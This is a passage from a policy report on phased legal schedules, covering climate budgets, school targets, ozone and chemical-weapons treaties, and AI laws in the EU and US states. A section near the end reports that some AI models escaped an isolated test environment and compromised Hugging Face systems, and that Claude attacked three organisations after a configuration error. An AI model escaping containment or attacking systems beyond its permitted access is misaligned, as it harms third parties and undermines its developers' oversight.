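| EU renewables | Advisory targets for 2010 | Binding 2020 targets with advisory path | About 22% against a target of 20% | Cheaper wind and solar; pandemic |

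Regulators change schedules when the schedules are failing, which distorts any comparison of the years before and after the change. Suppose ten identical programmes each have a single final date, and a parts shortage delays five of them by two years. Legislators add interim milestones to those five. When the shortage ends, the five finish, and each appears to have failed without interim milestones and succeeded with them, even though the milestones may have had no effect.

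The railways fit this pattern to some extent, because by 2015 they had already spent seven years on design. In California, the same problem makes removing the early steps look more harmful than it may have been. The board dropped them because batteries were not ready, and the 2003 requirement then failed partly for the same reason, so the order of events alone does not show that removing the steps caused the failure.

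Selection also affects who gets steps in the first place. Congress gave the most steps to the cities with the worst smog and the longest to go. Those cities did worse than the mild ones, but they would almost certainly have done worse under any schedule, so the comparison is not good evidence that steps are harmful.

Two kinds of evidence are less affected by this problem. One is a forecast made before the schedule changed, like the one GAO collected from the railroads, although an industry asking for more time will tend to forecast a late finish. The other is a difference in schedule that does not depend on progress. The smog lawsuits come closest to this, since courts restored the steps in three cities and left them suspended in others that were also behind. But campaigners decide where to sue, and they may prefer places where they expect to win or where the air is worst. The comparison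 also covers only five or six cities, so one hot summer could determine its result.

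## Governments bound by phased targets

A federal court could restore the smog steps because it had power over the agency that dropped them. A national government with a parliamentary majority is harder to hold to a schedule because it can change the law that sets its targets, and it often appoints the people who check its progress. Whether its interim milestones are binding therefore depends on who else can act when it misses one and what they can make it do.

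### Britain's five-year carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 makes a minister responsible for cutting the country's net greenhouse gas emissions to a fixed level by 2050. The target was originally 80% below the 1990 level, and in 2019 Parliament changed it to 100%, or "net zero". The interim milestones are carbon budgets, each of which limits total emissions over five years. The government must set each budget 12 years before it starts, according to its guide, *Carbon Budgets*.

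A limit on a five-year total discourages countries from delaying their emissions cuts. If a country has a budget of 500 million tonnes and emits 110 million in each of the first four years, it can emit only 60 million in the fifth. A target for the fifth year alone would not limit emissions in the first four.

The Climate Change Committee, an expert body created by the Act, recommends the level of each budget. According to *Analysis*, by the British energy and climate think tank ECIU, the government can set the budget higher or lower, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The table gives the budgets in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each gas by how much warming it causes.

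| Budget | Years | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–12 | 3,018 | 36 under (1%) |
| Second | 2013–17 | 2,782 | 384 under (14%) |
| Third | 2018–22 | 2,544 | 391 under (15%) |
| Fourth | 2023–27 | 1,950 | Final statement due by May 2029 |
| Fifth | 2028–32 | 1,725 | |
| Sixth | 2033–37 | 965 | |
| Seventh | 2038–42 | 535 | |

The UK has met every carbon budget so far, but outside events explain much of its margin. The Climate Change Committee attributed about half of the third budget's surplus to the EU's emissions trading system, according to *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus'* (Gabbatiss, 2024), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Until 2020, Britain counted emissions from its power stations and heavy industry as its share of the EU-wide cap, which turned out tighter than expected. The committee attributed most of the rest to weak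 economic growth and the fall in travel during the pandemic. It also said the second budget's surplus was not due to policy.

The Act lets the government carry a surplus forward into the next budget. Its drafters meant this to reward early action, but the government can also carry forward reductions caused by a recession. It carried 88 million tonnes from the second budget into the third, against the committee's advice, and then did not need them. Adding the whole surplus from the third budget to the fourth would have raised the limit from 1,950 to 2,341 million tonnes. That is 9% more than the country emitted in the previous five years, so the UK could have increased its emissions and still complied.

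The Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) pointed out that the committee had always recommended budgets on the assumption that no surplus would be carried forward. The government accepted its advice this time, and The Independent quoted the committee's chair calling the decision sensible. But the Act still allows the government to carry a surplus forward. *Targets for effective climate mitigation governance in the UK* (Betts-Davies, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) proposes ending such transfers altogether. The American lead programme was a better case for banking, because a refinery could bank only lead that it had kept out of its petrol.

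The fourth and fifth budgets are also easy to meet because they date from when the 2050 goal was an 80% cut in emissions. The government did not change them when the goal changed, so the limit falls by 12% between the fourth and fifth budgets and by 44% between the fifth and sixth. The real drop is larger, because the sixth budget is the first to include international flights and shipping. Betts-Davies and colleagues calculate that the fifth budget allows yearly emissions 22% above the level Britain has promised other countries for 2030.

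A government can therefore comply with the law and still be far behind on its promises. In *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), the Climate Change Committee judged Britain well on track for the fourth carbon budget and found credible policies for the fifth. For the 2030 promise, which no budget enforces, it found credible plans for only 44% of the cuts still needed and no plans for 17%. Emissions fell by 1.8% in 2025, and that pace would have to nearly double to meet the 2030 promise.

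### What the courts could make ministers do

The Act has no fine for a missed budget. According to Fankhauser (2024), in *Scotland is ditching its flagship 2030 climate goal*, it relies on public pressure, political embarrassment and judicial review, in which a court decides whether a minister acted lawfully. Campaign groups have won two such cases. Both were about the government's plans, because no government has yet missed a budget.

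The Act requires the minister to prepare policies that will enable the country to meet its budgets, and to report them to Parliament. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth, the Good Law Project and an individual claimant challenged the government's 2021 plan. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver 95% of the cuts that the sixth budget required. The campaigners argued that the law required 100%, but lost on that point.

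The claimants won because the minister had not been given enough information. His briefing gave him the total effect of the policies, but not how much each would contribute or how the government would fill the remaining 5%. He therefore couldn't judge the risk of missing the target, and the Act makes him, not his officials, responsible for meeting it. According to the High Court's *FoE v BEIS summary* (2022), Parliament was also entitled to those figures. The judge ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

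The groups challenged that report too. The evidence in the High Court's *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security* (2024) shows how uncertain the plan was. On existing policies the country would emit 1,958 million tonnes in 2033–37, against a limit of 965 million, so new policies had to save 993 million. An early briefing to the minister classed just over half the required savings as medium confidence or better. Officials also warned him that the 95% could slip to about 85%. They told him the plans would be enough if departments delivered every one in full, but there would be little or no room for error later.

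The UK High Court found it irrational for the minister to approve the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan on the assumption that everything in it would work, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary, *UK High Court rules approval of government's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan*. Even without that assumption, the decision would have been unlawful, because nobody had told him which policies were likely to fall short.

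The case also shows that, after the first ruling, officials cited the judgment when they asked every department to explain what stood in the way of each policy and how it would get weak ones back on track by a set date. They preferred quantified policies because relying on the others carried "increased legal risk". A review that Fankhauser cites similarly found that civil servants were petrified of judicial review and used the law to persuade reluctant ministers.

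The judges only made the government write a better plan. The deadline for this third plan was May 2025, later extended to October because of the 2024 election. The new plan projects slower cuts from transport and buildings than the unlawful one it replaced, which the Climate Change Committee attributes to slow progress and weaker policy. The plan also relies on machinery that removes carbon from the air or from chimneys for 17% of the reductions between 2031 and 2037, but gives little detail on who will build it. ClientEarth, one of the claimants, credits the litigation with better scrutiny and better information for Parliament, a more modest achievement than lower emissions.

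### A budget for 2038 and a promise to repeal

In June 2026 the government asked Parliament to approve the seventh budget at the level the committee recommended. The Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The day before, the Lords had voted 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret about energy prices and farming, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The statement has no legal effect.

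In 2008, 465 members of the Commons voted for the Climate Change Act and five Conservatives voted against it, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Ward (2025) notes in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* that keeping this promise depends on her party winning a majority at the next general election. Reform UK, then leading in the polls, promised to drop the net zero target.

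One Parliament can't stop a later one from repealing its laws, so these budgets bind a government only while it lacks the votes or the wish to change them. A company deciding in 2026 whether to build a heat pump factory has to guess whether the 2038 limit will exist, and the theory of time inconsistency predicts that this uncertainty will make it invest less. Setting budgets 12 years ahead helps only if investors expect the Act to survive an election. The pledge to repeal the Act shows that the budgets constrain ministers, since a party would have little reason to repeal a law that ministers could ignore.

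### Scotland's yearly targets

Scotland has its own climate law and chose yearly targets, which give a government much less flexibility than five-year totals. Kerr describes their history in *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets)(Scotland) Bill*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament. From 2010 ministers set the targets in batches at least 12 years ahead, and could allow for faster progress in some years than in others. In 2019 the Scottish Parliament replaced these with targets that followed a straight line between 2020 and 2030.

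The Climate Change Committee, which advises Scotland, recommended that it cut emissions by 70% from 1990 levels by 2030. In the final debate, the Labour Party and the Liberal Democrats proposed 75%, the Greens proposed 80%, and the government agreed to 75%. Scotland later changed how it counts emissions, and in 2023 ministers lowered the 2020 target from 56% to 48.5% but kept the 2030 target at 75%. This raised the cut required between 2020 and 2030 from 1.9 to 2.65 percentage points a year.

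Scotland had missed nine of its 13 yearly targets by the time it published figures for 2022. Emissions that year were 50% below the baseline, short of the 53.8% target. Scotland met the original 2020 target only because emissions fell by 12% in the first year of the pandemic. In March 2024 its adviser, the Climate Change Committee, concluded in *Scotland's 2030 climate goals are no longer credible* that most indicators, such as tree planting and heat pump installations, were off track. To meet the 2030 target, emissions outside electricity, aviation and shipping would have to fall nine times as fast as in the previous nine years.

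A month later the responsible minister accepted in the Scottish Parliament that the 2030 target was "out of reach" (McAllan, 2024, *Climate Change Committee Scotland report*). She kept the 2045 date for net zero and replaced the yearly targets with five-year budgets. Fankhauser calls the decision the most brazen violation of a statutory climate target so far. No court ruled on the decision, because the Scottish Parliament changed the law.

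The steps can be seen as a failure. They were formally binding for more than a decade, but ministers missed most of them, and the only consequence was a report on how they would make up the shortfall. The 75% target may even have done harm. The committee told members of the Scottish Parliament that Scotland's chief law officer would not allow ministers to publish a climate plan that failed to meet the legal targets. No honest plan could meet them, so ministers did not publish the draft due in November 2023. The committee thought the target had probably been delaying real action.

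The government instead blamed the British government's decision to weaken its own climate policies, which it said had made the draft impossible to finish. The committee's chief executive at the time was not sure why that would require a delay.

On the other reading, the interim targets exposed a failure early. Scotland admitted in 2024 that it would miss a 2030 target, and with only the 2045 date it might have said nothing for another decade. But yearly targets were a poor way to detect failure, because emissions vary with the weather and, as the Climate Change Committee told ministers, it is hard to tell from a single year whether a policy worked or the winter was mild. The Committee based its March 2024 verdict on heat pumps, trees and how fast builders and suppliers could work, all of which an adviser could have tracked even if the targets had been advisory.

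Breaches are also a poor measure of effort. Scotland had halved its emissions by 2022 but was breaking the law, while the UK as a whole halved its emissions only in 2025 and was comfortably within its carbon budget. The outcomes differed because the two parliaments had set different targets. Scotland's breach gave a real early warning, but it pointed to a problem with the target as much as with the government.

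The new budgets follow the committee's advice and took effect in October 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Reducing greenhouse gas emissions*. They limit average yearly emissions to 43% of the baseline in 2026–30, then to 31%, 20% and 6% in the three budgets that follow. The old law's straight-line path would have allowed an average of about 30% in 2026–30, so Scotland can now emit roughly two fifths more in that period. Friends of the Earth Scotland calculates in *Scottish carbon budgets "slow down" climate action* that a 75% cut might not be reached until 2036.

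Ministers again have a legal duty to meet each budget, but they now have a plan that their advisory body finds credible. Its chair said so about the draft plan for 2026–30 in *Whatever happens in the election we see continuity of purpose*, an article in the Scottish political magazine *Holyrood*. In the terms of the earlier chapter on theory, Scotland used the missed steps as information and changed the goal, though only after nine misses.

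### Germany's missing path after 2030

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the opposite problem, a schedule that stopped too soon. The country's 2019 climate law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 and set yearly limits for sectors such as transport and buildings. For the years after 2030, it required only that the government set further limits in 2025. A group of mostly young people brought the complaint.

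The court held that the constitution required lawmakers to spread the burden of cutting emissions fairly over time, though it did not find the 2030 target too weak. Government advisers had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards as its share of a tolerable amount of warming. The law's path to 2030 would leave less than one billion tonnes of that, well under two years of emissions at the 2019 rate. Because almost everything people do still involves burning fuel, the state would then have to restrict daily life drastically and at short notice. The court therefore reasoned that present emissions were already limiting people's future freedom.

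The judges also wanted the path for cutting emissions set early enough for people to plan. They thought companies would develop alternatives to fossil fuels faster if they knew how little they could emit in the 2030s. Economists give the same reason for setting interim steps, which the court made a constitutional duty. Fankhauser points out that the case depended on the plaintiffs' rights, not on any breach of a statutory target.

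The court gave lawmakers until the end of 2022, and they acted within months. The new law required a 65% cut in emissions by 2030, 88% by 2040 and net zero by 2045, with yearly targets in between. The 2030 target was stricter than anything the court had demanded. An election was due that September and climate was a leading issue, so the ruling was not the only reason for the new law.

The sector limits were less durable. If a sector exceeded its limit for a year, the responsible ministry had three months to present an emergency programme. Transport exceeded its limit year after year, and in 2023 it emitted 146 million tonnes when its limit was 133 million. In 2022 the government's expert council declined to examine the transport ministry's programme in detail because it was obviously inadequate. Two environmental groups sued, and in November 2023 a Berlin court ordered the government to adopt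 proper programmes for transport and buildings.

The government appealed and changed the law. In April 2024 the transport minister warned that he might have to ban driving at weekends to comply, and parliament voted for the amendment that month. Since July 2024 the sector limits have served only as a guide. The government must act if official forecasts show, two years in a row, that the whole country will exceed its total allowance up to 2030, and it can choose where to make the cuts.

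There is a good case for the change, because a tonne of emissions from a car does the same damage as a tonne from a steelworks, so a country saves money by cutting wherever it is cheapest. But Germany's total emissions fell sharply in 2023 partly because its heavy industry was producing less, and under the new rule that slump offsets the delay in transport. A ministry that misses its old limit no longer has to answer for it. Germany dropped the sector limits, which were the easiest steps for outsiders to enforce, soon after outsiders had enforced them.

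### American schools and the year 2014

America's No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every pupil in the country to be proficient in reading and mathematics by the school year ending in 2014. Each state wrote its own tests, defined proficiency, and set interim milestones for the share of pupils who had to pass each year on the way to 100%. A school that received federal money for poor pupils and missed the milestone two years running had to let its pupils transfer elsewhere. After further misses it had to pay for tutoring, then replace staff or change its curriculum, and finally reorganise.

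To prevent back-loading, the law required states to raise the mark in equal increments, at least every three years after the first increase. But it did not require equal spacing. For reading in primary schools, California started at 13.6% and planned eight increases of 10.8 points, with one in 2005, one in 2008 and one in each of the six remaining years. Halfway to the deadline, its schools had to have made only a quarter of the required gain.

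The Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, found in 2008 that nearly half the states had back-loaded their targets in a similar way. State officials may have expected Congress to revise the law, which was due for renewal in 2007, before the steep increases began. Several states also made the targets easier to meet by lowering the score that counted as proficient.

Congress did not renew the law, and the steep increases in the targets took effect. The share of schools that missed their yearly target rose from under a third in 2006 to nearly half in 2011. Arne Duncan, the education secretary, warned in 2011 that 82% might miss it that year. His forecast was far too high, and he had a reason to alarm Congress because he was asking it to change the law.

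Duncan then began to grant waivers to states, and more than 40 received one. These states no longer had to reach 100% by 2014. In return, they had to adopt demanding standards for school leavers and judge teachers partly by their pupils' progress. Washington state lost its waiver in 2014 because its legislature would not require the use of state test scores to judge teachers. Nearly nine in ten of its schools then counted as failing. Congress replaced the law in 2015 and left states to set their own long-term goals.

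The federal government could in principle withhold money from states, but courts held that parents could not sue to enforce the law. When half the country's schools were in breach, the government was in much the same position as a regulator facing hold-up. Schools did not have to conspire to bring this about, because almost none of them could meet the 100% target.

The steps had some effect before they collapsed. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that had no such system before 2002 with states that already had one. They found clear gains in mathematics among nine- and ten-year-olds and no gains in reading. So a schedule with an impossible end can still improve results in its early years, while its interim milestones are within reach. Later, the label "failing" covered so many schools that it no longer distinguished the bad ones.

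### Stepped cuts under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty with a timetable of cuts. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The first version required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs, then cut it by 20%, and finally by half at the end of the 1990s. As industry developed substitutes, governments tightened this schedule to end CFC use completely by 1996.

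The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a later timetable for phasing out CFCs. They had to freeze their use in 1999 and cut it by 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 and 100% by 2010. A fund supported by rich countries has approved several billion dollars to help them convert their factories. Countries have phased out more than 98% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

Each government reports every year how much of each chemical its industry produced, imported and exported. A committee of ten members reviews the cases of countries that miss a step. The country usually gets a plan with new yearly targets and money to carry it out. If it does not cooperate, the other countries in the treaty can suspend its treaty rights. Russia and several of its neighbours announced in 1995 that they could not stop using CFCs by 1996. They received extra time and foreign funding, and Russia closed its last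 production lines in 2000. This resembles the soft deadline in Green and Taylor's model.

The treaty also allows exemptions for particular uses. After 1996, members could approve small amounts of CFCs case by case for purposes such as asthma inhalers, so a few difficult products did not delay the phase-out for the rest.

Governments' reports can be wrong, but here air samples provide a check. In 2018 scientists found from such samples that emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

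This treaty was easier to keep than a climate law because a few companies made most of the CFCs, the largest of them already had substitutes in development, and members could not freely trade the chemicals with non-members. The phased cuts gave those companies a reason to sell the substitutes sooner, though no one knows how much slower the change would have been with only an end date.

### Destroying chemical weapons

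The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stockpiles. Members had to destroy 1% of the most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The table shows when they reached each step.

| Share destroyed | Treaty date | United States | Russia |
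|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | On time | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | 2023 | 2017 |

The schedule left more than half the work to the last three years. The 1% step was still useful, because a country can't destroy 1% of its stockpile without a working plant, trained staff and inspectors on site. Russia lacked the money to build such plants in the 1990s and missed that step by three years. The other members therefore knew by 2000 that the final date was at risk. The United States, Germany and others helped pay for Russia's plants.

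American delays had a different cause. People living near two of the storage sites opposed burning the weapons, so the army had to develop chemical methods of destroying them. Officials could not have predicted this from the tonnage, and the United States was ahead of schedule until 2002.

The treaty allowed no extensions beyond April 2012. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile and Russia about three fifths. In December 2011 the members had voted 101 to one, with Iran against, that the countries concerned should finish as soon as possible, set their own completion dates and report regularly. They imposed no penalty and did not change the goal. They could have restricted both countries' rights or taken the matter to the United Nations, but expelling the two largest possessors would have ended the inspections. The United States destroyed its last chemical weapon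 in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

Albania, South Korea and India, which had far smaller stockpiles, finished between 2007 and 2009, within a few years of the original date. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American military strikes, and its schedule was set in months instead of years. It missed two early dates for shipping its chemicals out, and foreign navies removed the last of the declared stock in June 2014. The closely spaced deadlines kept up the pressure, but they applied only to what Syria had declared, and inspectors later concluded that its forces had gone on using chemical weapons.

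### Who can move the date

The governments in these cases missed steps under almost every kind of schedule, but what happened to their goals varied more. Russia and the United States finished late. Scotland's 2030 target, Germany's sector limits and America's 2014 goal no longer exist in their original form.

In those three cases, the authority that found the targets inconvenient could remove them, either by a vote of its own parliament or by granting a waiver. Neither Russia nor the United States could rewrite the weapons treaty alone, and each had an interest in seeing the other finish. A treaty limiting AI would have the same advantage if rival states signed it. A country can still leave a treaty, but leaving is more visible than amending a domestic law, and the other members may respond.

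Who sets the interim targets also matters, though expert advice alone does not make them effective. Britain has followed its adviser's figures and met its budgets, but the early budgets were too loose to require much. Scotland's parliament chose its number during a debate, and American lawmakers chose 100% because they did not want to say which children could fail. The states then set their own paths to 100%, and many postponed the hardest part. The most successful schedule, the one for ozone, started with cuts that industry could make and became stricter as its engineers reported progress. In theory, this should have led firms to hold back progress to avoid stricter targets (the ratchet effect), but competition probably prevented that, as in Puller's account of refrigerators.

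Whether a government controls what is measured is a more useful distinction between these cases than how precisely it can be measured. Inspectors could weigh chemical weapons to the tonne, but the states that held them still missed the deadlines for destroying them. A state can close a CFC factory or build a destruction plant, but its emissions also depend on the weather and the economy. The fall in emissions during the pandemic counted toward Britain's targets, and it was the reason Scotland met its 2020 target. American states had too much control over their measure, since they could redefine student proficiency.

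When a target was missed, the ozone and weapons treaties combined a new date with money and closer inspection, and the work continued. The school law went straight to escalating sanctions, which became unusable once half the schools were subject to them. British courts have ordered the government to produce new plans, a sanction small enough for a judge to impose without causing a political crisis. The German court's order was stronger because it required programmes that would cut emissions at once, but parliament removed the duty before the government had to comply.

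These comparisons rest on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, especially in how hard the task was. Replacing CFCs cost much less than replacing every boiler and car in a country, so the ozone schedule might have held under much weaker rules. No government has ever made every child proficient, so the 2014 goal would have failed under any rules. The chemical weapons treaty gives the best evidence that interim milestones can help with a difficult task, because Russia first missed a step seven years before its final deadline, and foreign money followed. But the United States, the richest member, met the first two steps on time and still missed the final date by more than Russia, a much poorer country.

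## Dates and compute thresholds in AI law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, also sets a phased schedule, though most of its duties fall on companies. Lawmakers staggered those duties over three years. After two years, some had started on time, but lawmakers had postponed the largest group. The same institutions set all the dates, so this contrast is easier to interpret than one between countries.

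The Act bans a few practices outright and puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The first draft, in 2021, had no provisions for general-purpose models, which can underlie thousands of applications. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recounts how lawmakers added separate duties for the developers of these models in 2023. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had pressed for these duties.

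### The timetable so far

| Date | Duties | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; AI training for staff | Started on time; lawmakers softened the training duty in 2026 |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Started on time, without enforcement |
| August 2026 | Commission's powers over those developers | Started on time |
| August 2026 | High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | Moved to December 2027 |
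| December 2026 | New ban on AI that makes fake intimate images | Started on time |
| August 2027 | General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | Not yet due |
| August 2027 | AI that serves as a safety part in regulated products | Moved to August 2028 |

Nobody had to wait for a technical standard or a certificate before the first bans took effect, because a firm complies with a ban by not doing something. The training duty began on the same day and required companies that build or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it. Almost 18 months later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that also moved the high-risk dates, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support staff's understanding. Lawmakers said the original duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones most.

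By August 2025 the large model developers could work from a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission had published three weeks earlier. By the same month, the member states were supposed to have named the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems, and the amendment gives their delay as one reason for the postponement.

By August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff and a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, notes that the amendment left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026. The national authorities got more time, until August 2027, to open at least one "sandbox", a supervised setting in which firms can try out AI systems.

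### Why the high-risk date moved

The high-risk duties are broad. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to turn such words into tests. A firm that follows them is presumed to comply. Without them, each firm has to decide what accuracy is appropriate in, say, a hiring tool and defend its answer to an inspector.

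The standards were late, and so was other help the regulators owed. The Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but the law firm Paul Weiss notes that these were still in draft when the amendment appeared in July. The smog programme had the same weakness, because states had counted on federal rules that the EPA issued almost two years late.

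Standards committees and governments were the ones that fell behind, so this was not a clear case of hold-up. But the effect on firms was similar. A firm that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained nothing over a rival that had waited, and both now have a reason to doubt the December 2027 date.

The change came late, which made this worse. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, talks between Parliament and the national governments failed in late April 2026, and the two sides reached a deal on 7 May. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. A careful firm therefore had to spend most of a year preparing for a date it expected lawmakers to drop.

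The postponement also gives firms longer to escape the rules, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment specifies that a provider that has lawfully sold a single copy of a type and model before that date can go on selling others of the same design without new certification. An AI provider therefore needs only one early sale, while American truck operators who wanted to avoid the 2007 standard had to buy each truck early. But software changes much more often than a diesel engine, so a provider that updates its product heavily will soon lose the exemption.

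### A start tied to readiness

The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, was to start the high-risk duties after it decided that enough standards and guidance were available. The duties for uses such as hiring would begin six months after that decision, and those for AI in regulated products after twelve months. If the Commission made no decision, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

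The final law dropped the readiness test and kept only those last two dates. If the standards had been ready on 1 December 2026, the hiring rules would have started on 1 June 2027 under the proposal, six months earlier than under the final law. Lawmakers gave up a possible earlier start in exchange for a fixed date that companies can budget for.

Tying a law's start date to readiness spares firms from having to comply with rules that nobody has explained. It also gives whoever controls readiness a reason to delay. Employees of the regulated companies sit on the committees that draft standards, and if readiness were the only test, they could postpone the law by drafting slowly. The fixed final dates would have limited that delay.

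The amendment requires the Commission to publish guidelines on how the AI rules fit with product safety law by 1 August 2027, and a voluntary template for monitoring products after sale by 2 September 2027. Those dates fall a few months before the December deadline, so they could work as an early warning. But the amendment sets no such date for the standards, and its preamble says only that the Commission should ensure that support for them is in place "in due time".

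### Why the duties on model developers kept their date

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, tell the companies that build on them what they need to know, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, including by simulated attack, protect them against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents.

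These duties could start without the standards or the enforcement authorities in 27 countries that the high-risk rules needed. One office enforces them against a small number of companies, and the Code of Practice took the place of the missing standards. Many of the duties are also procedural, like the American increments of progress, so a company can show that it has written a document even if nobody has agreed on how safe a model should be.

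The date also held because the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, which made them close to advisory at first. That year gave developers time to adjust and the AI Office time to hire. Delaying enforcement may be better than postponing the whole duty, because firms must start work and the regulator finds out what is missing before it has to fine anyone. The high-risk rules had no such period, so lawmakers had to either enforce them without standards or move the date.

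None of this shows that developers complied in substance. Enforcement of the phase that took effect on schedule has barely begun, the Commission has imposed no fine under these rules, and outsiders cannot see most of what the companies send to the AI Office.

### Advice with a duty behind it

Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other groups took part in drafting the Code of Practice. More than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta declined. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

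The Code is advisory, so ignoring it breaks no law, but the underlying duties are binding. If the AI Office questions a signatory, the company can point to what it did under the Code, while a company that did not sign has to make its own case from the beginning. This gives developers a reason to follow the Code even though nobody can enforce it. The EU's renewable energy law for 2020 similarly combined binding targets with an advisory path, although that path set dates and the Code describes methods.

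The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because following one does not create a presumption that the developer complies. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, but the Commission can still judge a code adequate, as it did with this one.

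The arrangement suits a field in which testing methods change every few months, since officials and companies can revise a code without reopening the law. The drawback is that companies help write the advice the regulator will use to judge them. Uuk accepts that critics can reasonably ask whether regulators should rely so heavily on a voluntary text. The answer depends on whether the AI Office will act against a signatory that follows the Code badly.

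### The first use of the new powers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests, after a testing partner's configuration error gave it real internet access.

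On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand information, and it used that power in October. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and had the replies by 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

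Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that internal research models and pre-market tests mostly fall outside it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

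The official's reading is awkward because a developer's duties over a test would begin when its containment failed, while another developer with equally poor containment but better luck would owe nothing. Bloomberg's sources suggest a stronger argument, that the escapes point to a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to KultureGeek, the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, a duty that would apply before any escape. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

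The dispute over schedule design is about where to place milestones. The Act's main duties on models start when a company puts a model on the market, but the most capable models exist for weeks or months before then, when developers run their riskiest tests on them. A milestone at release comes too late to prevent harm in the laboratory.

### Staged duties in American states

The United States has no comparable federal law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that the current administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or pre-release tests. None has become law, so the binding duties come from the states.

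| From | State | Main new duty |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| January 2027 | New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| January 2028 | Illinois (SB 315) | Undergo an independent audit every year |

California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so a company that meets New York's limit will usually meet California's too. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, which gives developers a year under it before the first audits. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

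A developer that operates in all three states must first write the plan, then report quickly when something goes wrong, and then undergo an outside check, although no legislature planned this sequence. The order resembles the American increments of progress, in which the easily checked paperwork comes first. The sequence is also harder to dismantle than the EU's timetable because no state can postpone another's dates, though Congress could override them all.

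California's law also lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company's safety policy is otherwise advisory, since the company can rewrite it. The American railway regulator similarly fined railroads for missing hardware milestones that they had scheduled themselves. Both approaches give companies a reason to promise little, because they can be penalised for breaking their promises.

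The penalties are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the trade publication The Paypers, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with the EU's 3%.

### Lines drawn in training compute

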